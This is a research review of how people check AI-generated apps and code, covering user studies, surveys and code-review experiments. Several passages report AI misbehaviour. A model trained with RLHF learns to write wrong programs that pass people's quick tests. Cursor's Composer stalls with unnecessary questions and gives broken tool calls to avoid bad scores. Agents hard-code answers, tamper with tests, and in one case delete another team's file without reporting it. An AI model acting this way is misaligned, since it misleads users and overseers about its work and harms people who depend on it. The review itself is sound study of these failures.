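People often see little difference in quality between two programs, even when they can run both. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports near-ties in 41% of BigCodeArena's data, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, an older site where people compare written answers. This counts against the idea that running two programs usually makes the better one obvious. It doesn't show that running code makes people indecisive, because the two sites also differ in their tasks and voters.

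### People who know the subject but not the code

Few of these studies focus on people who can't read code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) does, but its participants judged plain-language explanations of code, and the researchers encouraged them to distrust the AI.

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to that of someone using a preview. Its 18 participants, most of them data journalists, made interactive maps, and half of them had little experience with JavaScript, the language the maps were written in. Each participant used GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and two versions of cartokit, a tool that writes the code as the user changes the map through menus and sliders. One version of cartokit also accepted written requests. All 18 participants reproduced a published map with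 each version of cartokit, but only nine did with Copilot.

Throughout the study, participants checked correctness mainly by looking at their maps. The researchers found that this was not always enough, even though they had given participants a picture of the map to reproduce. That picture is a far better reference than most people have when checking a budget app. The study doesn't measure the value of a preview, because participants could see their maps with all three tools.

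Looking at the output worked best when something had plainly gone wrong. One expert asked Copilot to colour the power plants on a map by category, and noticed that the new version no longer sized them by capacity. Copilot gave more than half of the participants code that displayed nothing. Those with little programming experience knew that it had failed but couldn't work out why, so they typically told Copilot that nothing had appeared and reworded their request slightly, which usually failed again.

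A correct result could also look wrong on screen. One participant with little JavaScript experience used cartokit to map broadband access in US counties. Each county's symbol was supposed to grow with its access rate, but all the symbols looked the same size. The participant read the code, found that symbol size increased evenly from the lowest rate to the highest, and concluded that most counties probably had rates near the middle. Someone who saw only the map might well have asked the AI to fix the symbols.

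## Models trained to pass people's quick tests

Calculations of what a few tests can show about an app assume that its faults are unrelated to how people look for them. This assumption fails once developers train the model on the results of people's checks, because training then removes the faults that the checks reveal and may leave the rest.

Suppose a model makes 100 budget apps, 60 correct and 40 faulty, and a quick trial exposes 24 of the faulty ones. Of the 76 apps that pass, 60 are correct, so a user can be 79% confident in one that passes. The developer then trains the model until all its apps pass the same trial. In 12 of the 24 cases the training fixes the fault, and in the other 12 it only hides the symptom. The model now makes 72 correct apps instead of 60. But because all 100 pass, the trial no longer helps users tell correct apps from faulty ones, and they can be only 72% confident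 in an app that passes.

### Training on two simple tests

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. One of their experiments used programs that the evaluators could run.

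The researchers started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and programming problems from the APPS collection. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Wen's team had too few human ratings of programs to train a model to predict them. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate these checks, the team instead rewarded the program-writing model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a puzzle, defined as the two that its earlier programs had passed most often.

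This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The verdicts' correlation with actual correctness was only 0.49, so people's judgments followed the two easy tests more closely than correctness.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen's team had hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were careless, so the remaining ten were probably more diligent than most people trying out an app.

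| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs judged wrongly | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Training the model raised evaluators' approval of its programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs' correctness. Afterward, evaluators were wrong nearly half the time, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests than before.

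Evaluators rated their confidence on a five-step scale, and most of the additional mistaken approvals came at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Some of these may have been guesses by undecided evaluators, since a wrong verdict at 75% paid $2, the same as answering "unsure". But the pay was the same for both versions of the model, so guessing explains the increase only if the trained model's programs left more people undecided.

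### Why the wrong programs passed

In one puzzle, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and customers pay with notes of 25, 50 or 100. The original model's program had a line that checked the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and evaluators easily spotted it. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests that the evaluators wrote for it.

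Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The model had never seen these tests, so it can't have memorised the answers. Training on easy tests had led it to write programs that handled the kinds of input people tend to try.

The trained model's code was also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied more on tests, which these programs were good at passing. Non-programmers already rely on trying the program, so unreadable code would make little difference to them, but they would also have missed the line in the original cinema program.

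Passing more of the evaluators' tests did not always mean a program was closer to correct. Wen's team reports scores on the full set of tests for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program scored higher than the original model's in two pairs and lower in the other two. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%.

The researchers also trained a version that they rewarded only when its program passed every test for a puzzle. When evaluators judged its programs on 160 of the 250 puzzles, more of the programs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than after training on two tests. The evaluators' confidence also matched the results better. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem, which developers can reduce by training against stricter checks than users make.

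### How much weight the result can bear

Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, and a test of the average increase gave p = .049. With only ten evaluators, a slightly different result from one of them could have raised the p-value above the usual .05 threshold. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, is the main critique of the experiment. They examined its code and found that it cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions before the model saw them and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that sees only part of a puzzle often can't solve it but may still pass two easy tests. The length limit may also have rewarded dense code, which would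 help explain why people found the model's programs hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues think these flaws probably inflated the results significantly. Wen's team replied that truncation and limited information were realistic features of the design, although the original paper didn't mention them.

The result the critics failed to replicate comes from the other half of the study, in which the model answered questions about long stories. When they gave a newer model the full stories, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They didn't rerun the human evaluation in either half, and nobody else appears to have done so. They would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the programming result. The version trained on every test supports that view, since it presumably had the same limits and misled people much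 less.

Even without these flaws, the experiment would be weak evidence of how often today's apps mislead their users. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and current models would solve many of the puzzles. The reward came from simple tests instead of human ratings, so the experiment shows what training against a predictable, shallow check can do. Whether training on people's approval of running apps has the same effect depends on how shallow their checks are. Trials of 30 seconds are common on BigCodeArena, which suggests that many of these checks are shallow.

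### Training on users' reactions

Some toolmakers now train models on what users do with the output. Cursor, whose code editor Karpathy used for MenuGen, trains its coding model, Composer, this way. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor turns users' interactions into rewards and releases a retrained version every five hours. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

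Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It sometimes produced broken tool calls (requests to carry out an action, such as editing a file), and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Cursor argues that such tricks are a bigger risk in this kind of training than on a benchmark, but easier to catch. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when the model stalls, and the company can treat each trick as a bug report. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice. But a budget app that adds refunds to spending may draw no complaint for months, and an edit that stays in the code looks like a success even if it only looks right. Cursor's argument assumes that the reward captures what users really want.

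Many of Cursor's users can read code, so they are more likely than non-programmers to object to a bad edit. No published study appears to have tested whether training a model on non-programmers' approval of apps makes the remaining faults harder for non-programmers to find.

### Cheating on tests the model can see

A model can also pass a task's checks while violating the task's intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls reward hacking. If a user's test says that a budget of $600 and a bill of $45 must leave $555, the app could display 555 for those two numbers and get every other calculation wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026), a review, reports that current AI agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests.

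How the user describes the check may affect whether models cheat. In experiments with six leading models, Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, 2026).

A fixed answer is easy to expose because it fails when someone tries different numbers. The wrong programs in Wen's experiment were harder to catch because they passed tests that the evaluators had just invented. Someone with access to the code can also inspect it or have an AI judge do so. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. But Efroni warns that both AI judges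 and human inspection can be unreliable.

Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds four results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

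| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

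These percentages measure how often models cheat on the test, not how many apps contain hidden faults. An honest attempt can also have a bug, and the test doesn't measure whether users would notice the cheating. The differences between models still matter to users of app builders, who may not know which model wrote their app. A model with a low score may also cheat more on difficult requests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

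Users' reports suggest what people notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports, reward hacking in 6.0% and test tampering in 1.2%. Test tampering may be rare, or users may seldom discover it, since a rigged test is much harder to notice than a deleted folder.

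## How users check apps in practice

A model that learns to pass people's quick tests may keep the faults those tests miss, so it matters what people try. Geng and colleagues provide the most detailed record. They had 19 students build a household budget app in Replit, nine from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. After half an hour of training, each student had an hour to build the app while thinking aloud on a video call. Students could open the code at any time and use outside tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers then labelled what each student did in the recordings.

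| Action | Count | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a common case in the app | 1,067 | 58.3% |
| Reloading the app | 71 | 3.9% |
| Testing an edge case in the app | 26 | 1.4% |
| Writing a prompt | 377 | 20.6% |
| Managing Replit (accepting changes, going back to earlier versions) | 154 | 8.4% |
| Reading or editing code or logs | 135 | 7.4% |

Students took 63.6% of their actions on the running prototype and only 7.4% on code or logs. Each student took about one prototype action a minute. Of the 1,164 prototype actions, 91.7% tested common cases, such as adding an ordinary expense, and 2.2% tested edge cases, such as a negative number or an empty field. Nobody wrote or ran a unit test, which is a program that tests one part of the code.

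These students tried their apps far more than the voters on BigCodeArena, who typically decided within half a minute. But the students had an hour, a researcher watching and instructions to produce a working app, so people at home may well test theirs less.

Geng's team counted actions, not their duration, so in these percentages a long look at the code counts the same as a quick click. A student who adds a test expense after each of a dozen repairs is also counted as running a dozen common-case tests, although they all repeat the same idea. The absolute number of edge-case tests is therefore more informative than the percentage. The students ran 26 in 19 hours of work, and nine of the 19 students ran none. If a budget app mishandled refunds entered as negative amounts, those nine would not have found out.

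### Why students rarely tested edge cases

Geng and colleagues think many of the apps were too unstable for students to get that far. A student whose "Add expense" button keeps breaking has no reason to wonder what happens with an expense of minus $20. 61% of the students' prompts were requests to fix something that had gone wrong, which fits this explanation. Four students started over, three of them mainly to give the AI simpler instructions.

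Lack of teaching is a less likely explanation, because even the introductory course covered edge cases and required students to write tests for their assignments. However, people can know how to test and still not think to do it when no grade depends on it. If instability was the main reason, students whose apps became stable early should have tested more edge cases than the rest. Geng and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they didn't systematically analyse what students said while working.

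Six of the ten advanced students tested at least one edge case, compared with four of the nine beginners, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups differed much more in how they described problems to the AI. Both could see that a button didn't work, but the advanced students were better at explaining what was wrong with it. On average, 29% of the beginners' prompts gave the AI almost no information (such as "it's still not working"), compared with 8% of the advanced students' prompts. Seven advanced students referred to particular parts of the code in their prompts, but only one beginner did.

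Models have improved since that study, so today's users may reach a stable app sooner, but they still run into failures. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes a test in which researchers built four apps with each of three systems: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. They used the same prompts each time to create the app, then add a feature, reorganise the code and change a feature. They found 23 failures, or nearly two per build, with at least one in every app and every system, though they found them by comparing each version with expectations they had written beforehand. Most users have no such list, and some of the failures might not have held them up.

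Making apps more stable also won't necessarily lead users to test them better. Someone whose app works the first time has more time to try odd inputs, but less reason to suspect a problem.

### Testing with the code hidden

Geng's students could have read the code but mostly didn't. Thorgeirsson and colleagues built a vibe coding site with a chat and a live preview, and blurred the code as the model wrote it so that students couldn't read it. One hundred university students used the site for three tasks. All had taken an introductory computer science course, but like non-programmers, they could judge their apps only by using them.

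The students also had a finished sample app to explore and copy or extend, which most people lack. One of the apps planned a weekend's meals within a budget and nutritional limits, and a student unsure what it should do could open the sample to see. Even so, the students' apps scored an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no student averaged more than 0.83 across the three tasks.

The tasks had strict time limits, and several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution, so the faults in their apps can't all be blamed on poor checking. A student who knew a planner was broken when submitting it had checked it well enough, but the researchers graded the apps without reporting how students tested them or whether they knew what was still wrong.

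In the pilot study, ten students could explore the sample apps freely, yet some remained unaware of features that mattered for the task. The researchers then added a small banner that showed how many features the student had tried. In the main study, students had tried every feature of the sample before 297 of the 300 submissions. There was no comparison group, so the banner may not fully explain this result. But the pilot shows that people can explore an app and miss features, even when they have good reason to look for them. The banner tracked only whether students had used each feature of the sample, not whether their own apps gave the right results.

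In a study by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to build better apps, even though they couldn't see the code. The correlation was 0.39, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. Writing skill correlated with app quality at 0.29, but that link was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. The researchers suggest that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and gives them the vocabulary for precise prompts. Knowing computer science may also make people better testers, but the study didn't measure that.

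People who used language models more often did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.26). This finding was exploratory and has several possible explanations, such as weaker writers using AI more, but it counts against the idea that people become good at this just by using AI a lot.

### What beginners think of their own apps

Trying an app does not always convince people that it works. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day vibe-coding hackathon for beginners, where 31 students at a Brazilian university raced in teams to build apps. Of the 27 who answered a survey at the end, only three thought their team's app had no bugs. Twenty-two thought it had a small or moderate number, and two thought it had severe ones. Nineteen still considered the app mostly or completely functional, and 45% said they trusted the AI's answers.

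So people can spend hours with a running app and remain quite sceptical of it. But these were rushed prototypes that nobody would depend on the next day, and all but four respondents were studying computing subjects. Nobody tested the apps independently, so there is no way to tell whether the 22 counted the bugs correctly or just remembered the ones they had seen.

Few studies closely observe people with no programming background. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one of its authors, a primary-school teacher, made an app for managing school trips. The teacher wrote a specification, had AI Studio build the app, then tested it and got the bugs fixed. AI Studio made significant mistakes, but the teacher ended up with a working app without an expert's help.

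Writing the specification first helped because it gave the teacher something to check the app against. The teacher also knew how school trips work, so could spot errors of meaning that a programmer might miss. However, this is a single self-reported success, and the teacher had already made more than 20 things with Google's AI on an online course. It shows that a non-programmer can check an app methodically, but not how many do.

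### What experienced programmers do differently

Experienced programmers also use the preview, but they benefit more from it. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied five videos of programmers at work, about eight and a half hours in total. The programmers repeatedly asked for a change, looked over the new code and tried the app in a browser.

The programmers read the code very fast. Editors mark added lines green and deleted lines red, and the programmers often judged a change by the size and position of the coloured blocks, looking closely only when something caught their eye. One accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. Sarkar and Drosos found that programmers paid attention to the AI's comments, which can be as misleading as the false comment about ties in Ferdowsi's experiment.

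When an app didn't work properly, programmers could use browser tools that most non-programmers have never opened. The console lists error messages, and the network panel lists the page's requests to servers and the replies. Without these tools, a user who gets a blank screen can tell the AI only that nothing appeared. One programmer, who was building a site to help international students apply for jobs, got a blank screen, went straight to the console and found an error in the communication with the server. The app also tried to connect to the wrong database, which the programmer fixed by editing a settings file.

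Experts checked visual work much as anyone else would. A programmer making an animated diagram mostly looked at it and complained about the arrows. Another tried a chat app and realized it needed a stop button, which wasn't in the original plan. In such cases, programmers learned from running the app what to ask for next as well as what was broken.

Experts also accept flaws they notice. In a video outside the main five, a user building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, and the AI provided a calendar for picking a single date. The user had wanted a range of dates but hadn't said so, found the result good enough and carried on. Later the user explicitly asked for a range in another part of the app, but the new code still fetched only one date, which the user blamed on the earlier choice. Trying the app had shown the user the mismatch, but it seemed too small to fix until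 more code depended on it.

Four projects are a small sample, and people who record themselves for an audience may work differently from people working alone. The researchers had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the comparison because their videos included no non-programmers. Interviews and online posts in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) suggest that many vibe coders ask the AI when a programmer would read or change the code. Asking can be a sensible way to get an explanation, but the AI may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

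### What conversation logs can show

Researchers can watch only a few people this closely. AI companies have records of far more users, but chat records leave out most of what happens in the preview. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. The table compares the 12.3% of conversations that included artifacts with the rest.

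| What the user did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users who were making something gave more direction and did less visible checking. One explanation Anthropic offers is that polished output looks finished, so people see less need to question it. This is close to the worry about previews, and a slightly odd pattern supports it. Conversations with artifacts had more refining but less questioning, even though across the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the result were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning.

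Even so, the figures don't prove that people check artifacts less, mainly because trying an app leaves no trace in the chat. A chat log of Geng's study would have contained the students' 377 prompts but none of their 1,164 actions in the prototype. Only 12 of the prompts asked for clarification, so a classifier might well have marked the students as uncritical even though they were testing their apps about once a minute. Some of the extra refining in Anthropic's data may also come from testing, since a user who writes "the total is wrong" has presumably looked at the app's output.

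The tasks also differ. Someone designing a party invitation has far fewer facts to check than someone asking about a medical bill. The published figures for Anthropic's artifacts don't separate apps from documents and code, so the difference for runnable artifacts alone could be larger, smaller or absent. Even the largest of the three falls in checking amounts to only about one conversation in twenty.

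Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model as the judge, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis without the conversations. But it has little obvious reason to invent a finding that its users question Claude less when the output looks good, and it points out most of these limitations itself. A stronger study would combine the chat with a record of what users did in the preview, which the companies that run these tools are well placed to collect.

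### What people say they do

Surveys can cover checks that no log records. They can also compare non-programmers with professionals, which few other studies do. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources for its section on audiences and tasks but reached no finding about how novices and experts differ. Its categories recorded which audience each source addressed and did not compare the groups.

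*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) makes the comparison directly, using a survey of 162 people who vibe code. They were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. A third were professional developers, a third were novices who had taken courses or made small projects, and a third, whom the researchers call non-developers, had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answers.

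| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I carefully test or review the code before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I trust code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
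| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

"Run-and-see" checking was equally common in all three groups. The groups differed significantly only in the last two rows, which cover what people do after noticing a problem. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again and to give up. This fits what Geng's team saw in beginners, who found faults but struggled to describe them.

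All three groups also tended to agree that AI-written code sometimes looks correct but misbehaves when it runs. Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know that the code can be wrong, but their ability to deal with it depends on experience. They present this as a hypothesis because they asked people about their behaviour rather than observing it. People who know that AI makes mistakes may also still not know which number in their own budget app is wrong.

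Participants also answered a separate question about how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said "always". The most common answer among novices was "often". Non-developers' answers were more spread out, and theirs was the only group in which anyone said "never".

Part of this difference may be reasonable. 28% of the non-developers used vibe coding for work, compared with 69% of the professionals, and non-developers used it more for hobbies. Someone who makes a quiz for a birthday party has less need to check it than someone who changes a company's payment system.

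### Experience or hours of practice

The researchers then asked whether the differences came from belonging to a group or from habits that go with it. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. The model included how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours they spent on other coding.

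Group membership no longer had a significant effect, but time spent on coding other than vibe coding did. Each step up the scale for those hours was associated with about 15% higher odds of more frequent checking. How long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent on it made practically no difference to how often they checked. Thorgeirsson found something similar: computer science knowledge predicted better apps, but frequent use of language models did not. Both findings are correlations, and it may be that careful people are more likely to learn programming.

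The regression suggests that programming practice matters more than job title, but it does not support the idea that non-programmers check as thoroughly as professionals. Professionals and non-developers differ largely because professionals code more. About half the professionals spent at least 11 hours a week on coding other than vibe coding, while 46% of the non-developers did none. Once a model accounts for those hours, the group label explains little more, and the group effect disappears. The estimate for the label was also imprecise, with professionals' odds of checking more often 40% higher than non-developers', but the data consistent with anything from 17% lower to more than twice as high.

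The experience groups were somewhat imprecise. Participants described their experience in a screening survey and again about four weeks later. Of the 96 whose answers the researchers could match, a quarter changed their answer, mostly to novice. Only one switched between non-developer and professional, so the comparison between those two groups is fairly reliable.

An earlier review by the same team, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), gives a gloomier impression of how people check. It collected blog posts, articles and other accounts from 101 sources, including Karpathy's description of making MenuGen. Of the 132 passages it extracted about checking, 36% described people skipping checks, 29% testing or editing the code by hand, 18% trusting it uncritically, and 10% leaving the checking to the AI.

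These percentages are shares of passages, and one article could supply several, so they don't mean that 36% of vibe coders skip checks. The choice of sources also favoured careless behaviour, because the researchers looked for evidence of vibe coding such as "minimal or no testing" and excluded accounts of experienced developers who examined the code critically throughout. This made sense for a review of vibe coding in the strict sense, but it means the percentages can't be used to estimate how often people in general check AI-written apps.

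The categories also overlap. The review's "skipped" category included people who relied only on whether the program ran, which is almost the same as "run-and-see", a category with 2% of the passages. In the later survey, run-and-see looked very common and skipped checks looked fairly rare, but much of that contrast probably comes from the labels. Someone who runs an app once and moves on could count as skipping the check in the review and as doing one in the survey.

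### Reported and observed testing

At least half of each group in the survey agreed that they carefully test or review AI-generated code before using it, and at least half agreed that they define tests or other checks before or while they prompt. But none of the 19 students in Geng's study wrote a unit test, and nine never tried an edge case.

Respondents may have exaggerated, as people often do about good habits, though the survey was anonymous. Both results could also be accurate, because the survey statement combines trying the app with reviewing the code and doesn't specify which inputs people try. A student who spent an hour making 50 ordinary entries in a budget app could honestly claim to have tested it carefully, even though the later entries would reveal very little that the earlier ones hadn't. A "check" that someone defines in advance might be a unit test or just a plan to see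 whether the chart moves.

The studies also covered different people and projects. Geng's students were making an app for a study, while the survey's participants described their own projects, which were more often small scripts than web or mobile apps. A script that renames holiday photos needs different tests from a shared budget app, and people may check more carefully when they care about the files. The logs of young beginners learning Python don't answer the question either, because they don't show how closely anyone looked at the result.

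A survey could capture actual behaviour more accurately by asking about the last app a person made. "What did you type into it before you started using it?" leaves less room for a flattering answer than "Do you test carefully?", and researchers could compare the answers with the app's logs. Nobody appears to have done this with non-programmers yet.

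## What reviewers catch by reading AI-written code

A person reading a budget app's code can find the line that mistakenly adds refunds to spending, even if they wouldn't have thought to test the app with a refund. Reading is therefore the main alternative to trying the app for people who can program, though readers also miss a lot.

### How code review works

Developers on a team usually propose a code change by opening a pull request, and a review page shows the added and removed lines. Automated tests often run at this stage. A colleague then reads the change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the developer merges the change into the product.

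Review helps keep code tidy and ensures that more than one person knows how it works. Its record at finding bugs is less clear. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes from reviews were functional, such as corrections to faulty logic. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. The 15% figure doesn't measure the share of bugs reviewers miss, because the total number of bugs was unknown.

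### Where reviewers look

In an early experiment, Tang, Chen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 28 people, mostly students, as they checked and repaired three Java programs (*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, 2024). GitHub Copilot had written the faulty parts, including code that gave a zoo's lions feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could run the code as well as read it.

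The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = .042). They also spent more time with their eyes fixed on the screen. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said they hadn't realised an AI had written the code.

Khojah's team tested whether an AI label alone changes how people review code. They recruited 32 software professionals from 20 organisations to review four Python files each. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the team labelled some passages as AI-written. Each passage carried the label for only some reviewers, so any difference in their reviews had to come from the label.

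Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, spending about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on one 25-line passage. However, their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time without being more thorough. That seems a little harsh, since rereading lines is also a way of being thorough. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. The files in their own study contained planted faults, but they chose not to measure how many the reviewers found.

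Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they looked for different things in code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. If reviewers do the same at work, those who trust AI most are probably the most likely to miss a plausible but wrong calculation.

### Counting the errors people find

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) counted the errors that reviewers caught. The 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each of these programs and five in a third that the participant had never seen. A typical error changed a plus to a minus or shifted a limit by one. Participants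 had to find the errors by reading alone, using a description of what each program should do.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Made with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Finding two-thirds of the errors in an unfamiliar program in about four minutes is a good result, and few people would manage it by clicking around an app. But the conditions were favourable, because each program was a single short piece of code and participants knew that it contained errors.

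Memory also helped participants find errors in the first two programs. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's. Memory wouldn't help with a real AI mistake, because the mistake is there from the beginning and the reader has never seen a correct version. The result for unfamiliar code is therefore a better guide to how well people review an AI's work.

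People did much worse in an experiment that was closer to ordinary work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

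Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They fixed 75% of the defects in a task that involved totalling a member's charges, including refunds and cancellations, but only 8% in the hardest task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. They gave these ratings after finishing, so the experiment can't show whether checking the code made them more confident. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

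Programming skill made a large difference. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference, which fits what Thorgeirsson's and Fawzy's teams found.

Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have made them more careful, though they also had more practice by then.

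The experiment doesn't separate reading from running, both of which helped people find the tie-breaking fault in the live-programming study. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students learned from hidden tests whenever the code failed. They often fixed the planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt. This is encouraging for teaching, but it is little evidence of whether the students would have spotted the bugs without the tests.

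### Automation bias and the illusion of understanding

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the system did not flag. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. For example, many people think they know how a sewing machine works until someone asks them to explain it.

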